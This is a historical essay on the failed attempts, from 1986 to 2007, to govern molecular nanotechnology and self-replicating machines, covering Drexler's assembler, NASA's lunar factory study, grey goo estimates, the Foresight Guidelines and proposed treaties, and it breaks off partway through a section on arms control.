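# Why governance of molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating machines stalled, and what that predicts for AI

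## What was to be governed: molecular machines that copy themselves

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing in which tiny machines would place molecules exactly where a design calls for them. No such system existed when debate about it was most active, from roughly 1986 to 2007, but engineers, activists and arms-control scholars proposed guidelines, research moratoria and treaties for it, largely because the machines might be able to copy themselves. None of the proposals became binding. The rules that governments did write covered very small particles, a different subject that had also come to be called nanotechnology. People who now want controls on artificial intelligence are again asking for rules about machines that may build their own successors, so it matters why the earlier effort failed.

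### One word for two things

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a small molecule. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the word "nanotechnology" to a wide public in 1986 with *Engines of Creation* (later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*). He used it to mean a technology that would handle individual atoms and molecules "with control and precision". People had always handled atoms in bulk, he wrote, from flint tools to silicon chips. His second book, *Nanosystems* (1992), worked out engineering details, such as how fast a molecular arm could move and how much heat it would give off.

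Most of what governments later funded as nanotechnology is a different activity. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) describes it as work on materials at scales below 100 nanometres, and notes that most of chemistry would qualify by size alone. Researchers care about that scale because matter behaves unusually there. Carbon, for example, can conduct electricity or block it, depending on how its atoms are arranged. The products are passive materials such as carbon nanotubes. They may harm people who inhale them, and Jacobstein expected regulators to handle this risk by extending ordinary workplace and environmental rules.

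The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the research programme that President Clinton announced in January 2000, was mainly of this kind. In 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, on a bill to fund such research. In its background paper for the hearing, the committee listed the health effects of nanoparticles among the more salient concerns and noted that many experts thought self-replicating robots belonged in science fiction.

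The worry about molecular manufacturing, if it works, is what people would make with it. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix distinguished it from "most nanotechnologies" as a likely source of global catastrophe. They worried as much about severe economic disruption and an arms race that ends in war as about runaway machines.

### Machines that build machines

The theory of self-replication is older than either kind of nanotechnology. After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show how a self-reproducing machine might work. A common objection was that no such machine could exist, because it would need a description of itself to make a copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would need to be described too, and so on without end.

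NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains John von Neumann's answer to how a machine could copy itself. A machine with an arm and a memory tape floats in a sea of spare parts. Following the tape, it picks up a part and tests whether it is the right one. It throws a wrong part back and joins a right one to those already in place. When the new machine's body is complete, the parent copies its own tape onto the offspring's blank one and switches the offspring on. The tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the machine first follows the tape as instructions and then copies it without interpreting it. Living cells do much the same with DNA.

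Von Neumann then gave a rigorous proof for an abstract version, a grid of squares that can each be in any of 29 states. The proof did not address a weakness of the physical version, which needs somebody to supply the parts. Engineers call this the problem of closure. A system has closure if it can provide every material, part and process it needs to build a copy of itself.

NASA became interested because of cost. In 1979 a working group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from a starting payload of 100 tons. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a technical survey, reports that an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, while one that first made copies of itself would need fewer than 20. At a NASA summer study in 1980, four participants broke away to design such a self-copying factory, with encouragement from the agency's head,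 Robert Frosch.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) designed a lunar factory in which robots would strip-mine soil and feed it to a plant that refined it, made parts and assembled them under a roof of solar cells. They assumed that the 100-ton "seed" would take a year to set up and could then produce its own weight in machinery every year. If every copy did the same, the number of seeds N after T years would follow from T = 1 + log₂N, giving 512 seeds after ten years. The hard part was closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. Earlier studies of space factories that did not replicate had put closure at 90 to 96 per cent, with the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and ball bearings, coming from Earth. This dependence can be useful, because cutting off deliveries stops the machine from copying itself.

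The NASA team considered how to control a self-replicating factory. Its instructions could include a cut-off after a set number of copies, and controllers on Earth could cut its power by radio. Smaller replicators, between about 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, worried the team more, because people might be unable to stop them once they had multiplied. The team also concluded that a machine would need at least four abilities, including self-inspection and automatic programming, to find and defeat its own off switch. They considered selling factories that could manufacture but not replicate, but foresaw a black market in kits to restore their ability to replicate. They found it "difficult to see how the rapid spread of such technology" could be stopped for long by any government or company. NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan.

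### The assembler and the arithmetic of doubling

Drexler shrank the replicator from the size of a factory to that of a bacterium. His assembler, in the 1986 text that Freitas and Merkle reprint, is a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape made of a bumpy molecule, and the bumps set the arm's movements. Conveyors bring fuel and raw material, and the arm forces molecules together until they bond, which Freitas and Merkle call mechanosynthesis. Drexler did not think assemblers could build everything that could exist, although a section heading in his book used the phrase "universal assembler".

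To copy itself, an assembler also needs the tape, the reader and some machinery to process its chemicals, and the tape has to describe all of these. Drexler put the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, one copy takes just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium needs in good conditions.

Ten hours contain 36 such periods. A single machine whose copies were sterile would leave 36 of them. If every copy goes on to make copies, the population doubles each time:

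2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines, and they would be hard to see. If the billion atoms in each machine are mostly carbon, each weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the whole population weighs between one and two milligrams. Thirty more doublings, which take a little over eight hours, bring the total past a tonne. This fits Drexler's remark that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, and it means that an observer would notice almost nothing until late in the process.

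The replicators in this example float in a bottle of prepared chemicals and stop copying themselves when the chemicals run out. A replicator would be more frightening if it could get what it needs from the natural environment.

Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build another like itself, so a machine that receives its instructions by broadcast is not one. Citing a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, he adds that molecular manufacturing does not need autonomous replicators. A factory of specialised tools would be enough, and a tool taken out of it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. A ban on autonomous replicators therefore need not have banned the industry. But it would not have removed the danger, since Jacobstein concedes that a determined and sophisticated group might still build them on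 purpose, though with considerable difficulty.

### Grey goo and its limits

*Engines of Creation* also warned that replicators tougher than real bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo and made the subject notorious. The general worry was older. Freitas and Merkle count the physicist Freeman Dyson among the first scientists to voice it, in a 1972 lecture.

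The first systematic attempt to put numbers on the threat came 14 years after the book. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, called the scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the living environment, and asked how fast it could go. He began with copying speed alone. The smallest plausible replicator that could live on biomass has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in perhaps 100 seconds. Its total mass grows as

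M(t) = M₀e^(t/τ)

where M₀, the mass of the first machine, is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and τ is 100 seconds. Living things hold about 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. On these figures the replicators would use it up in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Freitas then considered obstacles that would slow the replicators. Distance is a weak one. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the Earth, but releasing them at a million sites would cut that to 40 minutes. Scarce elements are a bigger obstacle, because the designs of the time used much more sulphur than living tissue or rock contains. Waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though another design might need less.

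Freitas's argument rests on waste heat, which limits how fast the replicators can spread. Turning biomass into diamond-like machinery would release roughly 100 megajoules for every kilogram built. Late in the process, the machines would have to slow down because so many working at full speed would boil or burn the biomass they feed on. If the Earth's average surface temperature may not exceed 27°C, the slowdown begins when the replicators amount to only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. A population that warmed the planet by only 4°C, which Freitas took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months. Faster replicators run hotter and can be detected sooner. Every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection if someone was monitoring for replicators.

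That is a large proviso, because the satellite surveillance and the defensive machines were only proposals too. The heat figure assumes chemistry that wastes energy. With nearly reversible reactions, for which Freitas knew of no design, the final doubling might take 1,000 seconds. Freitas also described solar-powered replicators that live in the air. Unless dust monitors detected them earlier, defenders would have about three and a half hours between a 1 per cent dimming of the sun and a fully covered sky.

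He was more reassuring about accidents, arguing that a machine able to digest the whole living world is so hard to design that it would almost certainly take a long and deliberate effort. If he was right, laboratory safety codes address the less likely route to disaster, and the more likely one, deliberate construction, is a matter for arms control. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply of May 2000, argued that even if every detail of the paper was correct, advanced warplanes and mass-produced nuclear weapons would arrive before anyone could destroy the biosphere, and the world would have to survive those first.

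### Too early, too late, and stalled

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty that Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, treat as still current. While a technology is new, people do not know enough about its effects to choose the right controls. By the time they have learned from experience, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have "accreted" around it, in the words of the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, and they obstruct control.

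Molecular nanotechnology was about as near the early end as a technology can be, with no assembler industry to resist regulation and no assembler to test. Freitas used his calculation to try to get some of the missing knowledge from physics alone. Replication could also shorten the period in which control is both informed and possible, because a machine that copies itself could go from rare to everywhere very quickly. The NASA team's black market in fertility kits illustrates the late end.

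Soft law is one way of acting early, through guidelines, codes and pledges that no court or regulator enforces and that their writers can revise as they learn. The Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a 1999 workshop, are an example. Others wanted to go further. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, who proposed in 2000 to "relinquish" the technology, and the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

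A proposed control has stalled if people have discussed it but nobody has adopted it or shown that it was unnecessary. A stalled control may have been wise or unwise. If someone had proved that assemblers cannot work, dropping the treaties would have been a sound decision rather than a stall. Soft law makes a stall harder to identify, because volunteers may follow a guideline for years while the binding rule that was supposed to come after it is never adopted.

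| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation* |
| 1992 | Drexler publishes *Nanosystems* |
| February 1999 | A workshop in Monterey, California, starts work on the Foresight Guidelines |
| January 2000 | President Clinton announces the National Nanotechnology Initiative |
| April 2000 | *Wired* publishes Joy's essay; Freitas issues his paper on grey goo |
| 2002 | Sean Howard proposes an "inner space" treaty |
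| November 2002 | Michael Crichton publishes *Prey*, a novel about self-replicating nanoscale robots |
| April 2003 | The House Committee on Science holds its hearing on societal implications |
| December 2003 | Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley debate assemblers in print; the US nanotechnology research act becomes law |
| 2004 | Drexler and Phoenix publish their paper on manufacturing without autonomous replicators |
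| April 2006 | The Foresight Guidelines reach their sixth draft |
| August 2007 | The collection *Nanoethics* appears, with Hughes's chapter on global regulation |

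## Guidelines and scenarios that the field wrote for itself

The first detailed rules for molecular nanotechnology came from people who wanted it built. Freitas and Merkle recount that members of the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that Drexler had founded, discussed regulation throughout the 1990s. In February 1999, Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a weekend workshop in Monterey to write up the results.

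Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, lists twelve participants: himself, Drexler, Merkle, Christine Peterson (later Foresight's president), Glenn Reynolds (a law professor at the University of Tennessee), James Bennett, Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde. They modelled their text on the US guidelines for recombinant DNA research and hoped that the organisations funding nanotechnology research would adopt it.

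### From Monterey to version 3.7

For a year the text circulated mostly at Foresight's own meetings, although Merkle attached it to his June 1999 testimony to Congress. The participants were still debating whether it was ready to publish when Joy's essay came out in *Wired* in April 2000. They invited Joy to a working session in May, where he proposed requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7, which the Foresight Institute then put on the web for comment, weakened this to a suggestion that developers who certified their compliance could get a discount on their premiums.

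Version 3.7 has general principles, followed by thirteen rules for developers and designers. One rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It is the only one that uses the word "must". The others use "should" or discourage a practice. For example, replicating systems should leave an audit trail, and evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system "is discouraged".

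The text also says that anyone could have the technology's products, unless the products threatened global security, but that only responsible actors who had agreed to the Guidelines should have the means of making them. Those who refused should, "if possible", be at a disadvantage in getting patents, technology and markets, though the text doesn't explain who would arrange this.

### How the safeguards would work

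The rules depend on the two-part test, under which a replicator must carry both the machinery and the instructions for making a copy of itself. A bacterium passes, but a ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, fails because its instructions come from elsewhere. In version 4, the Foresight Institute used this test to define a "self-replicating machine" and classed everything that failed it as non-self-replicating. In version 6, it used the same test to define an "autonomous replicator", so a machine can fail the test and still be a replicator of some kind.

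A machine with a *broadcast architecture* is designed to fail the second part. Drexler's original assembler carried its plan on a tape. In the alternative Freitas and Merkle describe, a central computer keeps the plan and sends it out one instruction at a time, for example as changes in pressure. Many small constructors receive each instruction, make the movement and wait for the next. Neither a constructor nor the copy it builds ever holds the plan, so they all stop when the operator turns off the transmitter. Similarly, a cell's nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes.

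This design has advantages besides safety. A constructor without a memory can be smaller and simpler, and an operator can switch it to a new product by changing the broadcast. But anyone able to imitate the transmitter's signal could direct the constructors. The Guidelines ask for encrypted instructions, to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation. Freeman Dyson, commenting on the Guidelines, found encryption the most interesting idea in them, as a defence against hijacking.

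The *vitamin architecture* deliberately builds in the dependence on outside supplies that NASA's engineers had encountered in their lunar factory. The designer chooses a part or fuel that the machine can't make or find in nature, so the machine can't keep copying itself once deliveries stop.

Freitas and Merkle give the example of a species of gut bacterium from which genetic engineers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The altered bacteria live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it. Such a barrier could fail, because thymidine exists in nature and the bacteria might find it outside the gut. Version 4 therefore calls for a requirement that is met only where somebody has deliberately provided for it.

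Either barrier could fail if the machines were able to evolve, since a mutant might no longer need its vitamin. Natural selection needs copies that differ from one another and pass on their differences. Version 3.7 tries to remove these differences by encrypting any plan stored on board, so that one wrong symbol turns the whole decoded plan into nonsense and the machine builds nothing. Without encryption, the same error might make a single part slightly longer, and the machine might still work. A machine can also check the plan with a checksum, a number calculated from it, and halt construction if the number is wrong.

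Freitas and Merkle report a gap in this defence. Chris Phoenix, Drexler's co-author on the 2004 paper, pointed out to them that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even though the plan was intact. Encryption does not protect against errors inherited this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, compared the problem to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their misfolding without any change in DNA.

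The last safeguard concerns what a replicator consumes. Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from evolving, competing with living things for resources, or using them as raw material. They wanted national and international law to prohibit all other replicators, which is more than the Guidelines asked for. Merkle said that devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment looked like "a fine thing to relinquish".

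Freitas and Merkle also catalogued 137 properties that a designer of replicators can choose, such as how many vitamin parts the machine needs and whether its offspring are fertile. They sorted these into 12 dimensions and four broad categories (Sipper, 2005, *Book Review*). Jacobstein took the catalogue into version 6 of the Guidelines and treated each property as a possible point of control, so that a design could have several barriers at once. This is a sensible way to design a machine, but nobody could measure how often the barriers would fail together, because nobody had a replicator to test.

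### Factories instead of replicators

Drexler and Phoenix argued in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that industry could do without self-replicating assemblers. A factory of specialised tools would be simpler and more efficient, since no tool would have to carry everything required to copy itself.

Version 4 of the Guidelines adopts the argument and illustrates it with a factory layout that Merkle published in 1997. The smallest machines join molecules into tiny blocks. Other machines join these into larger blocks, and so on up to products that a person can hold. The equipment does much the same job as the conveyor belts and robots in a car plant.

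The title kept the word "exponential" because factories can make factories. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, the introduction to a set of scenarios from 2007, forecast tabletop factories that could build their own duplicates in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a single factory would become more than a billion in 30 days, provided that people supplied the power and raw materials. This dependence on people makes it much less likely that the machines could accidentally escape and get what they need from the environment, but it doesn't greatly reduce the chance of a rapid build-up of weapons.

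Drexler wanted this change of subject. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that talk of runaway replicators had diverted attention from serious issues, including competition between states. But the change created a problem for the Guidelines, whose most distinctive rules were about replicators. If honest manufacturers had no use for replicators, those rules would constrain mainly people who meant harm, who were unlikely to follow a voluntary code.

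The paper could also support the opposite conclusion, because if a ban on replicators would not harm the industry, one of the better objections to a binding rule no longer applies. But version 4 still relied on voluntary compliance. It added a guideline against using self-replicating machines in manufacturing and said that assemblers were still a prudent subject to consider.

Lewis (2009) criticised the early guidelines for concentrating on autonomous replicators. He argued that molecular manufacturing would have other large consequences, such as leaving most people unable to earn a living. A system of sensors built to catch malicious replicators could also be used to suppress dissent.

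### Scoring a project

Jacobstein also recast the Guidelines as three scorecards in version 4, which appeared in 2004, after noticing that companies and government departments were starting to use self-assessment in their quality programmes. Users score themselves on each item from 0 for no compliance to 5 for high compliance. The cards for professionals and industry each have eight items and a maximum score of 40. The government card has eleven items and a maximum of 55, and covers matters such as clear mandates for regulators and research on defences.

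Suppose that an invented company keeps microscopic constructors in a sealed tank. Each constructor carries its own encrypted plan, copies itself, and can't work without a synthetic additive. On the industry card, the company might score itself like this:

| Item, shortened | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates itself in a way that fits the risks | 4 | It has a safety plan with some gaps |
| Distinguishes self-replicating machines from others | 5 | Its documents do so throughout |
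| Uses no self-replicating machines | 0 | The constructors pass both parts of the test |
| Limits proliferation and keeps an audit trail | 2 | Staff weigh the tank daily but can't trace copies |
| Encrypts instructions | 5 | It encrypts all of them |
| Avoids self-replicating systems unless approved and controlled | 2 | The tank is sealed, but nobody outside has approved it |
| Machines need something that people must deliberately supply | 5 | They need the additive |
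| Machines cannot evolve | 4 | Errors destroy the plan, but a faulty arm could pass on its fault |
| Total | 27 of 40 | |

Now suppose the company moves the plan to a computer outside the tank and broadcasts it. Under version 4's definition, the constructors would no longer count as self-replicating machines, so the third item would go from 0 to 5 and the total would rise to 32. The constructors would multiply as before, although the operator could now stop them.

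If the company instead keeps the plan on board and redesigns the machines to work without the additive, the seventh item falls from 5 to 0 and the total drops to 22. Leaving the instructions unencrypted would lower the total by the same amount. Yet the redesign may have produced a machine that can copy itself outdoors, the one thing version 3.7 had said developers must not do. Because the scores are added together, good paperwork can make up for a fatal design flaw, and the cards have no pass mark. The Foresight Institute said that precise scoring wasn't necessary at that stage and would probably come later.

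### Version 6 and the failure to win adoption

The 2006 text, version 6, kept the scorecards and moved further towards the nanotechnology that governments were funding. Its title changed from guidelines "on Molecular Nanotechnology", used in versions 3.7 and 4, to guidelines for "Responsible Nanotechnology Development", and it has a section on nanoparticles and their toxicity. Jacobstein preferred the term "productive nanosystems" for molecular factories and wrote that they might take more than a decade to mature. He also asked for research on an "immune system", a network of monitors and defensive machines that could respond to hostile replicators.

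The drafters had meanwhile become more confident in voluntary rules. Version 4 says that soft law may, in some instances, be as effective as hard law. Version 6 calls it "at least as effective" in preventing unsafe practices, without citing anything that had happened since Version 4. Both say that the Guidelines must eventually become specific enough to support a legal framework, perhaps with laboratory certificates, random inspections and penalties. Both also argue against bans, on the grounds that only the law-abiding would obey one.

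In June 2000 the nanotechnology company Zyvex became the first corporate supporter of the Guidelines. Freitas and Merkle, who report this, had both helped draft them while working there. The head of Zyvex, James Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge of adherence before they gave grants for advanced nanotechnology, which would have given the Guidelines some force. Freitas and Merkle do not name an agency that did this, or a second company that signed up.

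The Guidelines came closest to entering the law in 2003. Peterson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a member of Zyvex's board, testified at the House hearing that April and then advised on amendments to the research bill. The bill the House passed in May called for a study, within six years, of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The topics listed for the study were self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. Much of that list came from Foresight's agenda. The final Act asked only for a single study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible. Reynolds compared this to studying the feasibility of computer chips, because chemists had already demonstrated self-assembly.

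Foresight continued its efforts in April 2006, when its research associate David Forrest took version 6 to a US Senate committee meeting and the institute released the text the same morning. It also joined the International Organization for Standardization's work on nanotechnology. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* calls the pace there "glacial", with the delegates still lacking a ratified definition of the word "nanotechnology" after three years.

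In version 6, the drafters gave their own explanation, which is not in version 3.7 or version 4: "Explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult." Jacobstein does not say who objected. He thought the workshop succeeded in its other aim, which was to educate researchers and start a discussion.

His explanation is plausible, because a company selling nanotubes had little to gain from signing a document about weapons of mass destruction, but it is probably incomplete. The Guidelines were for organisations that sponsored molecular manufacturing, and very few existed in 2000. Foresight also had no grants to withhold, unlike the agency that issued the recombinant DNA guidelines, which funded the research it wanted to control. Nor had the drafters settled the science among themselves. Jacobstein's abstract for a later Foresight conference, *Technical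 Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, still listed as an open question whether the Guidelines were right to call self-replicating assemblers feasible.

### Scenarios and a roadmap

Another way to prepare for a technology that doesn't exist is to imagine the world with it. IEET's *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (2007) reports that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the advocacy group behind Treder and Phoenix's warnings, started doing this with a dozen experts from four countries. The number of participants grew to more than 50, on six continents. For several months they met by teleconference and online chat and wrote in shared documents. The Center's only instruction was to assume that nanofactories would arrive no later than 2022.

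The group's eight stories came out in December 2007. "Secret Military Development" begins with the Democrats winning back the White House in 2009, and "Presidential Commission" takes the form of an official inquiry into the origins of a crisis. The group said the stories were not predictions. Planners were supposed to test a policy against all eight and prefer one that held up in most of them, because a policy that seems robust in one story may be dangerous in another.

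Foresight Institute's *Eight nanotechnology scenarios sketch possibilities*, an early notice of the project, predicted that readers would object that the scenarios' dates were too early. The dates were too early, and 2022 passed without a nanofactory. The project had no visible effect on any government's policy. The scenarios assumed that the machines would arrive, so they would have given a minister who doubted this no reason to change his mind.

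The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticizes such exercises more broadly. As Urueña (2022) summarizes his argument in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, talk about the future can make one version of it seem inevitable, distract people from the present and give them an illusion of control. Urueña thinks this criticism is fair to attempts at prediction but too harsh on exercises in which people debate which futures are plausible and which they want. The 2007 scenarios fall somewhere between the two, because the participants were free to invent the politics, but the most disputed question, whether and when the technology would work, was decided in advance.

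A roadmap that appeared the same month took up that technical question. Foresight had started it in 2005 with Battelle, a non-profit that manages several US national laboratories, and the Waitt Family Foundation supported it. According to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Roadmap officially released* (2008), more than 70 researchers, theorists and business leaders worked on it for three years. Drexler's *Nanotechnology roadmap published* (2007) adds that national laboratories hosted three of the workshops and supplied many of the scientists.

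The Foresight Institute's *Productive Nanosystems Roadmap* ran to 198 pages, with another 210 pages of working-group papers. It set out how existing laboratory techniques might lead, step by step, to atomically precise manufacturing. One contribution, *Carbon Nanotubes* (Fifield, 2007), surveys how people grow nanotubes and what atomic precision might add. In the roadmap, a manager at Battelle expects effects on all industries in the next 10 to 30 years.

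The roadmap gained more institutional support than the Guidelines ever did, but it was a plan for building the technology, not for controlling it. Even its influence on funding is hard to establish. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology mentions a call for proposals from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on fabrication at near-atomic precision, and British grants for machines that build materials molecule by molecule. It says the American call followed a 2006 National Research Council report, so the call can't be credited to the finished roadmap.

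*Foresight Study on the Risk Governance of New Technologies* (Read, Kass and colleagues, 2015), a more formal exercise by European researchers, examined what might affect the governance of nanotechnologies in Europe over 20 years. By then, self-replication had dropped out of the subject, and the study dealt mainly with nanomaterials. The researchers interviewed 27 people, 11 of them from industry, and identified three uncertainties: whether rule-making would be closed and reactive or open and anticipatory, whether rules would be specific to nanotechnology or general, and whether officials and companies would judge public opinion correctly.

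The three uncertainties, with two possibilities each, give eight combinations. The researchers kept the four they found plausible and wrote a short story about each, set in 2034. In "Nano-Phobia Phobia", decision-makers wrongly think that the public rejects nanotechnology, and they write specialised rules in a closed process. "Size Still Matters" has the same mistake and specialised rules, but an open process. In "Nano for Growth", decision-makers judge public opinion correctly and use general rules, with a closed process. "Open Channels" combines the same correct judgment and general rules with an open process.

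At a workshop, 17 people then judged how well four tools of governance would perform in each story:

| Tool | Nano-Phobia Phobia | Size Still Matters | Nano for Growth | Open Channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical assessment | Weakly positive | Weakly positive | Moderately negative | Weakly to moderately positive |
| Health, safety and environmental risk assessment | Neutral | Moderately positive | Weakly to moderately positive | Neutral |
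| Technical standards | Strongly positive | Moderately positive | Moderately positive | Moderately to strongly positive |
| Codes of conduct | Strongly negative | Neutral | Neutral | Strongly positive |

Standards did well everywhere. Codes of conduct, a category that includes the Foresight Guidelines, had the most volatile results, because participants thought them largely redundant once the law required the same behaviour. Read and colleagues also examined existing codes, including those of the European Commission and the chemical company BASF. They found the codes not detailed enough to put into practice and saw little sign that other businesses were following the organisations that had taken the lead.

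These are the opinions of a small group of 17, nine from business and only two from regulators, and the European chemical industry's association paid for the study. A more serious flaw in the set of scenarios is that the public accepts nanotechnology in all eight combinations, and the only doubt is whether decision-makers realise it. The paper cites the rejection of genetically modified food as a warning, but it has no scenario in which people reject nanotechnology too. Its recommendations are mostly for further work, such as more scenarios, a review of which codes are effective, and a roadmap for governance.

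## Treaties and bans that were proposed, and the case that none could have worked

The Foresight Guidelines were voluntary. Other writers wanted rules that would bind governments, and between 1997 and 2007 they proposed a security regime, a renunciation of research, two draft treaties, a moratorium and a list of weapons bans. None became law. Critics thought nobody could enforce a ban on a technology that needs only a small laboratory and common materials, especially if a country that cheated might gain a decisive lead.

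### An arms race and a call to give up research

Mark Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, presented at a Foresight conference in 1997, that self-replicating factories would upset the stalemate nuclear weapons had produced between great powers. Each side would feel pressure to start a military build-up before its rival did.

Suppose, for example, that each side's factories double in number every day, roughly the rate the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology later forecast. A country that starts ten days early will have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many factories as its rival for as long as both keep doubling. Gubrud also expected warning times to shrink and older weapons, including nuclear ones, to become vulnerable. Countries might secretly send tiny sabotage devices into each other's territory, making it hard to tell a confrontation from a war.

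His remedy was an international regime that combined arms control, inspections, collective security and limits on armed forces. He thought this would take "unprecedented levels of cooperation and restraint" and could collapse if countries went on threatening each other. He left the terms of the agreement to others.

In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, Bill Joy argued that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He thought that nanotechnology, genetics and robotics could all give small groups the power of mass destruction. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and protected information, but for these technologies knowledge alone might be enough. Joy rejected Drexler's proposed "immune system" of defensive machines because it could itself attack the living world,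 as a real immune system sometimes attacks the body.

Joy wanted scientists and engineers to take a pledge like the Hippocratic oath, according to Lothar Ibrügger's *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* (2005), a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. Joy cited biological weapons as a case in which relinquishment had been the obvious choice. He may not have been certain how far to go. Glenn Reynolds notes in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003) that the press reported Joy qualifying his position in October 2000 and, four months later, being willing to forgo some research even if it could save lives. Relinquishment remained an appeal to conscience because it had no draft rule or government support.

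### Two treaties for "inner space"

In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002), Sean Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, went as far as writing treaty articles. He thought that an accidental catastrophe was unlikely but that nobody could rule out a deliberate one, since machines that multiply under control to destroy cancer cells could also be set to destroy healthy ones. He believed that no single treaty could serve both of the possible aims, regulation and abolition, so he sketched one for each.

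Version A follows the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 almost clause by clause, with atoms and molecules in place of the Moon. Any state could explore and engineer "inner space", but none could claim sovereignty over it. States would promise not to develop, test or deploy nanotechnological weapons, although soldiers could take part in peaceful research. Each government would have to authorise and supervise the work of its companies and laboratories, and would be liable for damage they caused abroad. It would also report the nature, location and results of the work to the UN Secretary-General, as far as practicable.

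States could verify compliance by visiting one another's facilities after reasonable notice, provided they opened their own. In the 1967 treaty this article applies to stations on the Moon, which would be few and hard to hide, while Howard's version covers every nanotechnology facility and device on Earth. He acknowledged the difference in scale and suggested borrowing language from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical arms. He did not yet know how inspectors would protect commercial secrets, or who would separate defensive military research from offensive.

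Version B would have required states to give up all nanotechnological engineering, whatever its purpose. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would have verified compliance worldwide. Its inspectors could have visited former research sites and places not yet monitored, and it could have referred offenders to the UN Security Council. Howard left the technical details to an annex that he did not write.

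Version B's broad scope is a serious weakness. Howard used a dictionary definition of nanotechnology that covers all work with dimensions below 100 nanometres, so the ban would have included much of chemistry and electronics. He accepted in a note that the same logic would also mean abolishing nuclear energy and nuclear research.

Howard said that he wanted to stimulate debate and saw no realistic possibility of early negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, had listed new weapons of mass destruction as a possible topic since 1978. But the topic was dormant and the Conference was deadlocked, and Howard called the forum an impractical place to begin. His drafts reached legislators when Ibrügger summarised both for the NATO assembly.

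### A moratorium on particles

The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that called for a moratorium, was worried about materials that already existed. Ibrügger dates its call to August 2002, and the group published *The Case for a Global Moratorium* the following year. It argued that data on possible harm were insufficient, and it wanted work on engineered nanomaterials halted worldwide until there were specific safety protocols for the people handling them. The halt would have been temporary, since governments and companies could meet that condition.

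The ETC Group's call for a moratorium got a clearer response than the other proposals. In June 2004, experts from 25 countries met in Arlington, Virginia, to discuss responsible research, and agreed that nobody should impose one. The group did not withdraw its call, though Ibrügger thought it seemed encouraged by the attitude of scientists and governments. Reynolds cites a 2003 study for Greenpeace that called a moratorium "unpractical and probably damaging", but warned that one might come anyway if the industry failed to regulate itself.

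### Limits that an inspector could check

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, made the most detailed proposals in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005). He found the idea of an Inner Space Treaty "not very convincing". He thought molecular assemblers should be taken seriously because they did not obviously break any law of nature, but he left them out of this study for lack of space. The study covered weapons that more ordinary nanotechnology might make possible, most of them ten or more years away.

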